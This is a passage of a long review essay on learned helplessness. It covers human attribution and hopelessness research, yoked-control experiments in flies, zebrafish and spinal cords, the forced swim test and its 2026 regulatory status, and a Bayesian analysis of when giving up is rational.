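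Frankel and Snyder suggested in 1978 that students stop trying after a failure in order to protect their self-esteem. A student who tries hard and fails again has good reason to feel stupid, but hardly trying provides an excuse. To test this, they gave students unsolvable problems followed by anagrams, and told some of them that the anagrams were very difficult. If students do badly because they expect to fail, this should have made them do worse. Those students did better instead, presumably because failing at something so hard wouldn't make them look stupid.

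This is hard to explain with the attributional theory, because the label applied to the new task and gave students no reason to expect success. Protecting self-esteem also explains several findings that Abramson and her colleagues had used as support, since it is more embarrassing to fail at problems that are supposed to be easy, or on a test that is supposed to predict college grades. But students looking for an excuse should be keen to say that they didn't try, and Hiroto and Seligman's students did not say so.

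In a 1980 review of the human experiments, Roth argued that a lack of control makes people helpless only if they notice it and expect it to continue, and that this depends on circumstances such as how much they have failed and how important the task seems. Her argument makes the conflicting results less surprising, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher who finds no effect can usually say that one of the conditions was missing.

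### From helplessness to depression

Seligman had proposed that learned helplessness could explain some cases of human depression, and the students provided an apparent parallel. In one experiment that Maier and Seligman describe, researchers counted how many anagrams in a row students had to solve before they noticed the pattern:

| Students | After inescapable noise | After escapable noise | Without noise |
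|---|---|---|---|
| Nondepressed | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Depressed | 5.9 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

Depressed students who had heard no noise were about as slow as nondepressed students who had heard noise they could not stop. Depressed students who had been able to stop the noise were much quicker, which suggests that a small success helped them.

Depressed people and the students in these experiments can do equally badly at anagrams for different reasons. Poor sleep or poor concentration would also slow someone down. The students heard an unpleasant tone or failed a few puzzles, and the experimenters told them afterwards that the task had been impossible, whereas depression lasts for weeks or months and often follows the loss of something important. Some critics thought that only a change in mood was relevant to depression. If they were right, a poor score on anagrams shows little about depression.

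Abramson and her colleagues also objected to the original model of depression. They pointed out that someone who gets $1,000 a month from a trust fund has no control over the money but isn't sad about it. They concluded that sadness comes from expecting something bad to happen, while passivity and slow learning come from expecting to have no control.

Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy built on this in 1989 with hopelessness theory. *Cognitive Vulnerability-Stress Models of Depression in a Self-Regulatory and Psychobiological Context* (Abramson, Alloy and colleagues, 2002) defines hopelessness as the expectation that something very bad will happen, or that something one badly wants will not, and that one cannot change this. According to the theory, hopelessness is enough to cause a particular type of depression, whose symptoms include sadness, low energy, suicidal thoughts and slowness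 to act.

A failed test can lead to hopelessness in three ways. A student may think the cause is stable and global, such as low intelligence. She may think the failure will have terrible consequences, such as keeping her out of medical school. Or she may think it means she is worthless. Whether she sees the cause as internal is less important than in the 1978 version and mostly affects her self-esteem.

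Some people tend to explain bad events in these ways. The theory predicts that this tendency makes them more likely than others to become depressed after a misfortune, such as a failed test, but no more likely without one.

### How strong is the link?

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly with questionnaires that ask people how they would explain imaginary events. *Relation Between Attributional Style and Subsequent Depressive Symptoms* (Huang, 2015) reports three earlier meta-analyses. The first, from 1986, found that depression correlated at about 0.2 with internal, stable and global explanations of bad events. The other two, from 1995, covered children and adolescents and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.41.

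Most of those studies measured explanations and depression at the same time, so depression might have caused the gloomy explanations. Huang therefore combined 52 studies that had followed a total of 12,594 people over time. Explanations of bad events correlated with later symptoms at 0.22 to 0.30. But people who explain events gloomily often already have more symptoms, and once Huang adjusted for this, the effect shrank to 0.10. If two people have the same symptoms now and one explains events a standard deviation more gloomily, she should later score only a tenth of a standard deviation higher on symptoms. Huang concluded that attributional style may not be a good target for treatment.

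This effect is small, but it may understate the link that the theory predicts. In the hopelessness theory, attributional style matters only for people who have experienced something bad, and Huang's average includes people who had not. The questionnaires are also unreliable, which makes any real link look weaker. The studies Huang averaged most often used a questionnaire whose full version had a reliability of only 0.54 in a study of 359 schoolchildren. Valentine, Pössel and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between attributional style and symptoms of depression in youth*, reviewed 153 studies and likewise concluded that most had probably underestimated the link, although these studies could not show whether the attributional style or the symptoms came first.

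Studies that also recorded bad events have supported the theory more. In 2002, Abramson and colleagues cited studies of children, adolescents and adults in which people with a negative style were more likely to become depressed after a bad event. In one, students who explained academic failures gloomily stayed in a low mood for longer after a poor midterm grade, while their explanations of social failures made no difference. The evidence that hopelessness was the step between the bad event and depression was weaker. Abramson and colleagues had developed the theory themselves, but *Development and Validation of an Abbreviated Form of the Cognitive Style Questionnaire*, by other researchers, describes the support for the claim about negative style and bad events as strong.

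Recent work on expectations supports these findings. *Reciprocal developmental pathways between future-related thinking and symptoms of adolescent depression* (2024) combined 22 longitudinal studies of 10,682 adolescents and found a correlation of 0.27 between negative thinking about the future and later depression. *Attributional Style as a Predictor of Hopelessness Depression* (2006) linked stable and global explanations to fatigue and slowed movement, the symptoms that most resemble an animal's passivity. However, few studies in Huang's review involved patients or people at high risk, so it is uncertain how much attributional style contributes to severe depression.

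### What survives default passivity

The 2016 revision removes some of the support for the attributional theory but does not refute it. In the 1970s, students and dogs seemed to give up for the same reason, so the dog experiments made the student experiments more convincing. If the dogs' passivity was not learned, the students' failures need a separate explanation, and the evidence for one consists of small experiments and modest correlations.

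Default passivity doesn't explain the students' behavior well either. It is supposed to follow prolonged adversity, and the students heard only a few minutes of noise. In Hiroto and Seligman's experiments, the students who listened without trying to stop the noise also had no control over it, but they did well on the later tests. Only those who had tried to stop it with a button that didn't work did worse. Failing may itself be stressful, and the students without control did report more frustration than those with it. But a simpler explanation is that the students' later performance depended on what they had concluded from failing, or on how it made them feel about themselves.

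For severe depression, both theories could be partly right. Abramson and her colleagues thought depression could have causes other than expecting to have no control, including hormones and chemical changes in the brain. Prolonged stress that makes people passive without any learning could be another.

Attributions might then matter mainly for recovery. On the revised account, expecting control protects against passivity, and someone who believes the cause of her troubles is permanent and affects everything has little reason to expect control. If so, a gloomy attributional style should do more to prolong depression than to start it. Huang's results can't test this because they combine depressive symptom scores without separating people who had newly become depressed from those who had failed to recover.

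## The same effect in flies, fish and isolated spinal cords

Fruit flies that cannot control heat or electric shock become less active than flies that can, even though their brains have about 135,000 neurons and no prefrontal cortex. The attributional theory depends on how a person explains a failure, and flies presumably cannot form such explanations. Researchers have found related effects in young zebrafish and in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain.

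If subjects with control and yoked subjects can behave differently even when they have no beliefs, the same difference in dogs does not prove that dogs have beliefs about control. Dogs may still have such beliefs, because different systems can produce the same behavior in different ways.

### Flies that cannot stop the heat

In *Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness* (2013), Zhenghong Yang, Martin Heisenberg and others at the University of Würzburg put single flies in dark chambers about three centimeters long. If a fly with control stopped walking for about a second, its chamber heated to 37 °C and cooled once the fly walked again. A yoked fly in another chamber got the same heat at the same times, whatever it did.

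Yang (2015), in *A systematic study of learned helplessness in Drosophila melanogaster*, reports results for 180 flies per group, including a third group that got no heat pulses. During the ten minutes of heat, the yoked flies reacted more and more slowly to pulses that came while they were resting. When a pulse came while they were walking, they reversed direction 24% of the time in the first minute but only about 7% of the time in the last four minutes. In the half minute after the pulses stopped, they were 46% less active than the flies that could control the heat, and their pauses averaged 8.1 seconds instead of 5.1. Yang concluded that the yoked flies had learned that nothing they did affected the heat.

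Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, repeated the experiment with 20 minutes of mild electric shocks and then tested the flies in several ways:

| Test after the shocks | Flies | Yoked flies compared with flies that had control |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in the same box | 220 pairs | Less active and slower, with fewer but longer pauses |
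| Walking in a shock box after handling | 34 pairs | Less active |
| Learning which half of the box gives shocks | 58 pairs | No learning in the first round, learning from the second |
| Leaving the box toward light | 44 yoked, 38 with control | Took twice as long |
| Walking in a heat box of similar size | 29 pairs | No difference |
| Walking in an open arena | 20 pairs | No difference |
| Courting a female | 20 pairs | No difference |

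In the open arena, both shocked groups walked less than unshocked flies, so the shocks mattered there but control did not.

The effect disappeared in every new setting, even in another small dark box. The result therefore does not meet Maier and Seligman's requirement of a test in very different surroundings. An older experiment comes closer to meeting it. Yang cites a 1996 report by Brown and others that flies exposed to inescapable shaking in a maze were slower to escape in a shuttle box 12 hours later than flies that had been able to escape the shaking. Brown had found a similar effect in cockroaches in 1988.

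Another problem is that the flies with control got shocks only while resting, whereas the yoked flies also got them while walking, which might discourage walking directly. Batsching and colleagues considered this very unlikely because heat and electric shock had such similar effects. But the yoked flies in the heat box had also been heated while walking, so the similarity does not rule out this explanation.

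The yoked flies had not lost the ability to walk. When Yang kept the chambers at 37 °C after the training, yoked flies walked about 83% of the time, as much as flies that had control. Heat may make flies move more, but a fly that had learned that walking is useless against heat should have sat still. Batsching and colleagues gave some yoked flies control over the shocks for another 20 minutes. For the first five minutes they behaved like flies that were still yoked, then gradually caught up with flies that had control throughout. This looks more like a change in disposition than a lost ability, although the failure in the first round of the learning task suggests a brief problem with learning too.

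Boyle's *Pass The Prozac* quotes Heisenberg's view that a trapped fly must balance saving energy against missing a chance to escape. On that view, the yoked fly has changed how it balances the two. The effect's short duration fits this view, as does Yang's finding that two more sessions, two hours apart, did not deepen the effect. In dogs, by contrast, repeated sessions made it last longer.

The effect is larger in female flies than in males, whereas in the wheel experiments only male rats benefited from control. *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response* also reports that male flies exposed to prolonged vibration without food or water failed to climb and, even when hungry, did not eat a sweet substance. Lithium relieved both problems. However, the study compared these flies with unstressed flies, not with flies that had control over the stress.

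### Young fish under shock

Young zebrafish are nearly transparent, which lets researchers record activity throughout the brain as a fish becomes passive. In *Neuronal Dynamics Regulating Brain and Behavioral State Transitions*, Andalman, Burns and colleagues (2019) gave fish 10 to 15 days old a mild shock every second for half an hour. The 33 shocked fish swam faster for the first five minutes, then slowed until they moved less than the 14 unshocked fish. When moved to a different tank with fresh water, they were still slow at first but recovered within half an hour. Other fish that went back to the original tank and water stayed slow.

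After the shocks, activity rose in only one region, the ventral habenula. This is the fish counterpart of the lateral habenula, which excites the raphe during shock in rats. During the shocks, its activity climbed steadily as more of its cells became active. Activating these cells made fish passive, and inhibiting them prevented passivity. Ketamine given an hour before the shocks delayed the passivity and prevented the rise in habenular activity.

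The raphe became less active during the shocks. According to *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish*, inhibiting its serotonin neurons also slowed the fish down. In rats, exciting such neurons causes passivity. Fish and rats therefore seem to become passive through opposite changes in raphe activity, unless the experiments involved different kinds of raphe cells.

All these comparisons were between shocked and unshocked fish. Andalman and colleagues also ran a yoked experiment in which some fish could prevent or reduce shocks by responding to a visual signal, while their partners got the same signals and shocks but had no control. At 21 to 28 days old, the fish without control stopped responding to the signal, while those with control continued. Fish aged 10 to 15 days showed no such difference.

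Andalman and colleagues had expected this, because zebrafish do not learn to link a signal or an action with its outcome until they are about three weeks old. But younger fish had become passive under steady shock. If they could not yet learn what their actions achieved, they had presumably not learned that their actions were useless, which fits the view that passivity is the default response.

### Counting failed swims

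Young zebrafish can nevertheless detect very quickly whether a swim has worked. In a current, a fish keeps its place by following the movement of the scene below it. In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues used this tendency to study giving up in fish without shocking them. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) continued the work with a similar method.

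The experimenters hold the fish in place with its tail free and project moving stripes beneath it. Whenever the fish swims, a computer shifts the stripes backward, as if the fish had moved forward. Then the computer stops responding, and swimming no longer changes anything. The fish swims harder for a moment and then stops for tens of seconds. Together, the two studies suggest the following sequence:

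1. The fish swims, but the stripes do not shift as they would after a successful swim. A group of neurons in the hindbrain fires and releases norepinephrine.
2. Norepinephrine raises the calcium level in nearby glia, which are brain cells that do not fire as neurons do. The calcium takes tens of seconds to fall again, so failures in quick succession add up.
3. The glia release a molecule called ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert into adenosine.
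4. Adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming.
5. The calcium level falls, and the fish starts to swim again.

In the second step, the glia act as an accumulator, a store that fills with each failure and slowly leaks. Suppose each failed swim adds one unit, a fifth of the total leaks away before the next swim, and the fish stops swimming when the level reaches three. If every swim fails, the level rises to 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and 3.36, so the fish stops after the fifth. If only every second swim fails, the level never exceeds about 2.8, and the fish keeps swimming. The real quantities are different, but any leaky store responds to how often actions have failed recently. It can therefore stop a failing action without measuring contingency, which would require comparing what happens after a swim with what happens without one.

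Mu and colleagues had already shown that the rise in glial calcium was necessary and sufficient for the fish to stop. Chen and colleagues separated the stopping from the burst of effort before it. Blocking one type of norepinephrine receptor prevented the stopping but left the burst intact, and blocking another type weakened the burst. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made fish spend less time passive without changing how often they struggled. The same norepinephrine signal therefore makes a fish try harder and then stop. Wortman and Brehm proposed that people also try harder before they stop, but explained this by people's expectations.

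In this method, each fish alternates between periods when swimming works and periods when it doesn't, and it sees different movement in the two. There is no yoked group and no later test on a different task. The experiments explain how an animal abandons a failing action within seconds, but not why it fails at a solvable task the next day.

*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* found that the same norepinephrine neurons also drove the response of glia to low oxygen, and that stimulating them changed both swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. Stopping futile swimming may therefore be one use of a more general system for saving energy.

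Glia also affect struggling in mammals. In *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* (2025), Michel, Osypenko and colleagues held mice by the head, which made them alternate between struggling and keeping still. Calcium in the glia of the lateral habenula rose while a mouse struggled and fell when it rested. Mice whose glia could not produce this signal properly struggled more often and for longer in total. Here too, the researchers did not compare mice with and without control. In fish, Duque and colleagues reported in 2025 that ketamine increases perseverance by changing the norepinephrine and glial circuit.

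### Learning below a cut in the spinal cord

The simplest of these systems is a section of spinal cord disconnected from the brain. In 1998, James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats high in the back, so no signals could pass between the brain and the hind legs. They attached an electrode to one hind foot. Whenever the leg hung down, the electrode touched salt water and the leg received a shock. The shock made the leg bend, which lifted the electrode out of the water. Over half an hour, the leg stayed up for longer and longer, and so received less shock.

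Each yoked rat received a shock whenever its partner did, regardless of the position of its own leg, and it did not learn to keep the leg up. Grau and colleagues then gave both groups control under the same conditions. The rats that had already had control learned fastest, and rats that had received no earlier shock also learned quickly. The yoked rats still did not learn to hold the leg up for longer, although shock made it bend as before, so they could make the response.

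This is a full triadic design, and later experiments from Grau's laboratory showed closer parallels to helplessness. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock prevented learning for up to 48 hours. Shock to the tail or the other leg had the same effect, so the deficit does not depend on accidentally punishing the trained leg for bending. Rats that could first control shock to a leg were protected, much like the immunized dogs.

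Grau and colleagues proposed that uncontrollable shock overexcites the spinal cord. Strong pain signals activate NMDA receptors and cause glia to release an inflammatory molecule, tumor necrosis factor. This leaves the cord generally more excitable and less able to make the specific changes that learning requires. Controllable shock instead raises the level of the protein BDNF, which supports learning and counteracts the harm. Regularly spaced shocks did not cause the deficit even when they were uncontrollable, much as warning or safety signals protected rats.

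In this explanation, shock itself impairs the cord's learning, and control prevents the impairment. The cord does not learn that its responses are useless. This matches the logic of default passivity, although the isolated cord has no raphe or prefrontal cortex.

But the spinal deficit cannot explain why ordinary rats fail in a shuttle box, because the brain normally prevents that deficit in an intact rat. Crown and Grau found in 2005 that uncontrollable shock did not impair the cord if rats received it before the cord was cut off from the brain. Fibers that release serotonin in the cord seemed to protect it.

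### How much the simple cases prove

The fly and the spinal cord both show a yoked difference, but for different reasons. The fly walks less and can soon be induced to walk normally, while the cord keeps responding and cannot learn. Since the causes can differ this much between two simple systems, we can infer little about the cause in a dog or a rat from a yoked difference alone.

The spinal experiments are the greater challenge to the original account because they reproduce several of its main findings. The isolated cord fails to learn after uncontrollable shock, the failure lasts into another day, and earlier control protects against it. None of these findings is therefore enough to show that an animal expects its actions to fail. Behavior that the isolated cord has not shown, such as the immunized dogs' extra panel-pressing, is better evidence for expectations.

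The spinal cord could be said to have expectations too, if the word only describes how past outcomes affect later behavior. Batsching and colleagues write of a fly's "outcome expectation", and Maier and Seligman use "expectation" for the workings of a circuit. But if the word applies to a few centimeters of spinal cord, it no longer implies that an animal has any view of its situation. The original account needed a stronger sense of the word to explain how helplessness carries over from a hammock to a shuttle box.

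An isolated spinal cord presumably feels nothing, so a yoked difference alone is not evidence of distress. The cord result also does not show that a dog lying on an electrified floor feels nothing. An isolated cord can pull a foot away from a painful stimulus too, and in an animal whose brain is connected, the same withdrawal usually comes with pain.

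## The forced swim test and whether passivity shows suffering

In 1977, Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the forced swim test as a quick way to find new antidepressants. Many researchers have since treated one form of passivity in the test, floating, as a sign of despair.

### From floating to despair

*From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States* (Pryce, 2026) describes the original procedure. An experimenter puts a rat in an inescapable cylinder of water for 15 minutes. The rat swims vigorously at first, then floats for longer and longer, moving just enough to keep its head above the surface. A day later the experimenter puts it back for five minutes and measures how long it stays immobile. Porsolt and colleagues gave the rats three doses of a drug between the two swims. Mice usually swim only once, for about six minutes, and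 get the drug beforehand.

Both types of antidepressant in use at the time reduced floating, and larger doses reduced it more. Porsolt and colleagues thought a floating rat had learned that it could not escape and was in "a state of despair". They took the drugs' effect as support for this view. If drugs that relieve depression in people make a rat struggle for longer, perhaps they relieve something similar in the rat.

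Planchez, Surget and Belzung (2019), in *Animal models of major depression*, call it a reverse inference to conclude that floating resembles depression because it responds to antidepressants. Aspirin relieves headaches and also slows blood clotting, so a clotting test could detect aspirin even though slow clotting has nothing to do with headaches. Floating could likewise respond to antidepressants without resembling depression.

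Several findings make it less likely that floating in the forced swim test shows depression. *Forced swim stressor* (Molendijk and de Kloet, 2021) reports that amphetamine and several other drugs that are not antidepressants reduce floating, as antidepressants do. Exercise, which may protect against depression, increases floating. Antidepressants also usually take weeks to help a patient but change a rodent's swimming within a day. And some rodents that researchers use as models of depression struggle more than normal animals when they cannot escape.

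The test could still be useful for finding drugs, whatever floating means. Petković and Chaudhury (2022), in *Encore*, say it detects older kinds of antidepressant well but new ones poorly. Whether it reliably detects even the older kinds is disputed. Molendijk and de Kloet report that Porsolt found SSRIs, now a common type of antidepressant, had no effect, while the British government says that every approved antidepressant increases swimming.

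*The invalidity of the forced swim test* (2026), a report by PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, cites a study of 109 compounds that large drug companies had put through the test. None is approved to treat depression. But the companies had tried fewer than a third of them in people with depression, and most experimental drugs fail anyway, so the lack of approvals is weaker evidence against the test than it seems.

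### No group with control

The forced swim test cannot show a helplessness effect, because no rat in it has control. Researchers usually compare rats that received a drug with rats that did not. The test also has no solvable task at the end. The dogs of 1967 lay still when a jump would have ended the shock, whereas a rat floating in a closed cylinder has no way to escape.

Pryce suggests offering the animal a rope or platform at different times. If it became less likely to climb out the longer it had floated, that would be some evidence that it had learned that nothing it did would get it out. An experimenter would also have to check that it wasn't too cold or tired to climb.

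In 1982, O'Neill and Valentino did let rats escape, but later descriptions of their experiment differ. PETA reports that some rats could get out during the first swim and floated as much as the others the next time. If so, earlier control made no difference, which counts against a helplessness effect. Molendijk and de Kloet write that the rats could get out during the second swim and that this did not reduce floating. That would look more like helplessness, since the rats would have been ignoring an escape route. In both descriptions, the effect of swimming did not carry over to inescapable shock, although one would expect it to if the rats had learned that they were helpless in general.

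Pryce's laboratory tested the effect of control directly in 2012, with 17 pairs of male mice from the same litters. One mouse in each pair could end a foot shock by crossing to the other half of a box, while its brother got the same shocks but could not end them. After three daily sessions, both could escape, but the mice that had lacked control did so much less often. Pryce considers their passivity adaptive, because they had learned in the same box that crossing achieved nothing. The experiment shows that mice can learn from a lack of control, but by Maier and Seligman's standard the test was too similar to the training to show that this learning carries over to different situations.

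### Floating to stay alive

Molendijk and de Kloet interpret floating as a switch from active to passive coping, in which a rat that has failed to find a way out saves its energy. In 2017, Commons and colleagues similarly argued that the test measures how an animal copes with a brief stress, while human depression is a lasting state, not a reaction to one event.

Much of the evidence concerns memory. In experiments by Jefferys and others, rats floated for about 30% of the first five minutes, 50% of the next five and 70% of the last five. The next day they again floated 70% of the time. Rats without adrenal glands, which make the stress hormone corticosterone, floated as much as normal rats on the first day but only 28% of the time on the second. A dose of corticosterone or a similar hormone soon after the first swim restored their floating on the second day. Anisomycin, which interferes with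 forming lasting memories, also made rats more active on the second day but not on the first.

These results show that rats remember something from the first swim. Porsolt, who thought the rats had also learned, could say they remembered that escape was impossible and that this made them despair. But *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* reports that rats also floated more if they had earlier got used to the cylinder when it was empty or held only four centimeters of water. This is harder for him to explain, because those rats had not yet learned that swimming was useless. They may have floated more because a familiar place alarmed them less.

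The best evidence that floating helps survival comes from an experiment by Nishimura and others, who left rats in the water for up to two hours. Rats that floated more during the first 15 minutes were less likely to sink later. The researchers didn't assign rats to float or struggle, so the ones that struggled might have been weaker or more frightened to begin with. And floating is a good strategy only when there is nowhere to swim to. Still, it makes little sense to interpret floating as giving up on living when the rats that floated more were more likely to stay alive.

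Molendijk and de Kloet also checked whether floating goes with a loss of pleasure, one of the main symptoms of depression. Researchers often test for this loss in rodents by offering them plain and sweetened water and measuring how much they prefer the sweetened kind. In 73 published experiments that used both tests, treatments that increased floating were no more likely than others to reduce this preference. The odds ratio was 0.75, where 1 means no association, but the confidence interval of 0.26 to 2.15 is wide enough that the data do not rule out a moderate link, though they do not support one.

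Few researchers now defend the claim that floating shows despair, although many still use the label. In a sample of 212 papers from 2018 to 2020, 58% described floating as depression-like behavior and 5% as coping. Molendijk and de Kloet wrote to the editors of five journals that often publish such papers. The editors who gave an opinion of the test doubted its value as a measure of depression, but they mostly left the matter to reviewers.

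Defenders of the test give other reasons for keeping it. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* notes that the test was quick and gave similar results in different laboratories. The University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study* defends it as a way to study how the brain responds to stress, a use that does not depend on what floating feels like. Molendijk and de Kloet also think this use is worthwhile, and describe experiments in which activating certain dopamine neurons made animals struggle more and inhibiting them made animals float more.

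### Where the test stands in 2026

Of the countries that still allow the test, Britain has moved furthest from treating it as routine. In 2022 the Home Office asked its Animals in Science Committee to review the test, and the committee published *Advice on use of the forced swim test* in 2023. The committee accepted the test for screening antidepressants and studying the biology of stress, but not for modeling depression or studying anxiety. The NC3Rs, a British body that funds alternatives to animal experiments, goes further and says the test does not reliably model even one symptom of depression.

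In the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025), ministers said they expected the regulator to assume that the forced swim test does more harm than its benefits justify, and that they hope to have alternatives for the remaining uses by the end of the current parliament. According to the Home Office's *Animal Experiments* (2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Britain has granted no licenses to use the test as a model of depression since March 2024, but may still allow it for screening antidepressants and studying stress. Only three licenses remained in November 2025, and all will expire by 2028. According to the question, the test was used 250 times in Great Britain in 2024.

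PETA lists the positions of other countries and organizations:

| Country or organization | Position on the test |
|---|---|
| Ireland | No use for modeling depression or studying anxiety disorders, and no swimming to exhaustion, following a report in February 2026 |
| New South Wales | Illegal since 2024 |
| Pharmacy Council of India | Told the bodies it oversees to review their use of the test in 2025, and again in January 2026 |
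| US Food and Drug Administration | Does not require the test for drug approval |
| 19 companies, including Pfizer, Roche and AstraZeneca | Have promised not to conduct, commission or fund it |

PETA also lists Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council among the funders that refuse or restrict support for the test, and it names more than 40 universities and institutes that have stopped using the test or would not allow it. Even so, *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test* (Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used tests in depression research.

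### Why stopping can be useful

The idea that passivity saves energy predates the forced swim test. In 1972 the physicians George Engel and Arthur Schmale proposed that animals and people have a built-in response, called conservation-withdrawal, for when neither fighting nor fleeing works. The body becomes still, responds less to its surroundings and uses less energy until conditions improve. Engel had earlier studied an infant, Monica, who was fed through an opening in her stomach. When a stranger approached, she went limp and her stomach produced less acid. She recovered when someone she knew came back. Like default passivity, conservation-withdrawal doesn't require a belief that action is useless.

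The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed a similar function for low mood in 2000. People waste time and effort if they keep pursuing a goal they cannot reach, and low mood makes them stop and consider alternatives. Nesse suggested that depression can develop when someone cannot give up such a goal. On this view, the floating rat differs from the depressed person because it has given up trying to escape.

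Neither proposal explains why an animal would stay passive once action has begun to work again. In 2015, Trimmer and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that even the best possible strategy can leave an animal passive in this way. In their model, an animal repeatedly chooses whether to make a taxing effort, which is rewarded only when conditions are good. Conditions change at random, and the animal finds out about them by making the effort.

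As a simplified example, suppose conditions switch between good and bad with a 1% chance each day, and an animal has just found that they are bad. If it stops trying, the chance that conditions are good after *n* days is ½(1 − 0.98ⁿ). If trying is worthwhile only when this chance is at least 30%, the animal should wait 46 days before trying again. Just before they try again, about three in ten animals following this rule will be inactive even though conditions are already good. If the daily chance of a switch were 10%, the animal would need to wait only five days.

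Trimmer and colleagues also found that animals used to good conditions can become inactive after a fairly short run of bad experiences. This may be because a long good period is evidence that conditions rarely change, so once they turn bad, the animal should expect them to stay bad for a long time.

The model shows that lasting inactivity can occur even when nothing has gone wrong with an animal's learning. It does not show that real animals, or people with depression, follow such a rule. It also is not evidence of what inactivity feels like, since a simple computer program could follow the same rule.

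### Stress without passivity

The rat experiments with the wheel compare passivity with other signs of distress more directly. Only the yoked rats later fail to escape, but control makes no difference to stress hormones or to the rats' reduced liking for sugar water. Baratta and colleagues report the same for autonomic responses (the automatic bodily changes that accompany stress) and for many immune responses.

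Only the yoked rats became passive, but the two groups did not differ in their hormones or their response to sugar water. Judging these rats by passivity alone would therefore wrongly suggest that only the yoked rats had suffered. An active animal may have been through just as much stress as a passive one, and curing an animal's passivity does not necessarily relieve the other effects of the stress.

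These other measures have problems too. Exercise also raises stress hormones, and an animal might drink less sugar water because it feels ill, not because it enjoys the water less. Control does affect some signs of distress, since yoked rats are more fearful afterwards. Baratta and colleagues conclude that control affects particular brain circuits and does not simply make the whole experience milder. Their conclusion fits the measurements but leaves open whether shock feels worse to a rat that cannot stop it.

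Researchers can ask people how they feel. Students in Hiroto's study found the noise about equally unpleasant whether or not they could stop it, while those in Hiroto and Seligman's study reported more frustration when they had no control. Lack of control may therefore cause frustration without making the noise itself seem more unpleasant.

### Adaptive does not mean painless

Someone who says that a passive animal is suffering may mean that being passive feels bad, or that whatever made the animal passive felt bad. Either could be true even if passivity is adaptive. Pain, for example, is adaptive because the hurt makes an animal protect an injured leg. Nesse thinks low mood is useful in much the same way. If he is right, the unpleasantness may be part of what makes a person stop trying.

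Floating is probably adaptive for a rat in the closed cylinder of the swim test. Being put in the water is almost certainly unpleasant, given the rat's frantic attempts to get out and the release of stress hormones. Much less is known about how floating feels. It might feel hopeless, or it might be a relief after struggling. PETA points out that the rats that struggled longer in Nishimura's experiment also defecated more, which may mean that they were more afraid. If so, floating might be less distressing than swimming, though this compares different rats rather than the same rat before and after it stops struggling.

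PETA can therefore argue without contradiction that floating is not despair and that the test is cruel, because its case depends on what happens to the rat in the water, not on what the rat feels once it floats. This distinction also matters for deciding whether to allow the test, because showing that floating does not model depression reduces the experiment's benefit but not the harm to the animal.

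An animal's passivity also doesn't prove that its surroundings were bad. In a 2015 review, the animal welfare researchers Carole Fureix and Rebecca Meagher pointed out that an inactive animal may be asleep, relaxed, ill, frightened, bored or in a state resembling depression. To tell these apart, an observer has to look at the animal's posture and alertness, what happened before it became inactive, and how it reacts when something changes.

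How an animal reacts to new or enjoyable things is especially useful for telling boredom from something like depression. A bored animal should be unusually interested in anything new, while an animal in a depression-like state should show little interest even in things it normally likes. Meagher and Mason found in 2012 that mink in bare cages approached all sorts of objects faster than mink in enriched cages did, even objects that mink normally avoid. Fureix and others studied riding horses that sometimes stood motionless with open eyes and a fixed stare, and found that they ate less of a flavored sugar block than other horses in the same stables. Although both groups could look merely inactive, the mink seemed to want more stimulation and the horses less.

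Another method is the cognitive bias test. An experimenter might teach a rat that a high tone means food and a low tone means a mild punishment, then play a tone in between. A rat that treats the middle tone as a bad sign is probably in a worse state than one that treats it as a good sign. The British government mentions cognitive bias tests, recordings of ultrasonic calls, and long-term observation in the home cage as possible improvements on measuring how long an animal floats.

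None of these signs is conclusive by itself, and neither is distress-like text from a language model. But several signs that agree would be better evidence than stillness, and they would be even more informative in a triadic design. If yoked rats judged ambiguous tones more negatively than rats that had controlled the same shocks, the lack of control would probably have made them feel worse, in addition to making them passive. If both groups judged the tones equally negatively, and more negatively than unshocked rats did, the shocks would have left both groups in a worse state, whether or not they had become passive.

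## How to tell helplessness from a reasonable decision to stop

An agent may have good reason to stop trying. It usually can't observe directly whether its actions have any effect, so it has to infer this from the results of its attempts. In that case, one can calculate how much failure justifies giving up and how far that conclusion should extend to other tasks.

### Ten failures

Suppose a task is either controllable, so that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, or uncontrollable, so that no attempt ever succeeds. An agent starts out thinking these equally likely, which means its belief in control is 0.5. Then ten attempts fail. In an uncontrollable task this was certain to happen, while in a controllable one the probability was 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

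belief in control = (0.5 × 0.028) / (0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.027

If success adds 10 points and each attempt subtracts 1, one more attempt gains 0.3 × 10 × belief − 1 points on average. This is positive only if the belief exceeds one third, so at 0.027 the agent should stop. An agent that considered only its next attempt would have stopped after two failures, when its belief fell to 0.329.

But an attempt also provides information. In this example, a single success proves that the task is controllable, which makes every later attempt worth 2 on average. Finding this out is worth more when the agent has more attempts left. After ten failures, an eleventh attempt is worth making if the agent has at least 57 attempts left. Judging whether an agent gave up too soon therefore requires knowing how long it expected to face the task, as well as how often it had failed.

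Suppose the agent then meets a new task, and its belief that it has control there is a weighted average of the lowered belief (80%) and the original 0.5 (20%). The result is about 0.12, and an agent allowed only one attempt will not try. If the weights are reversed, the result is about 0.41, and the agent tries.

Both agents drew the same conclusion from the same ten failures, and differ only in how much they assume the tasks have in common. Inheriting 80% means assuming that four in five new tasks will match the old one in whether they are controllable. If that is true, the passive agent does as well as it can, though it will miss some tasks it could have solved. It gives up far too often if the tasks have little to do with each other.

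### Expectations that carry over

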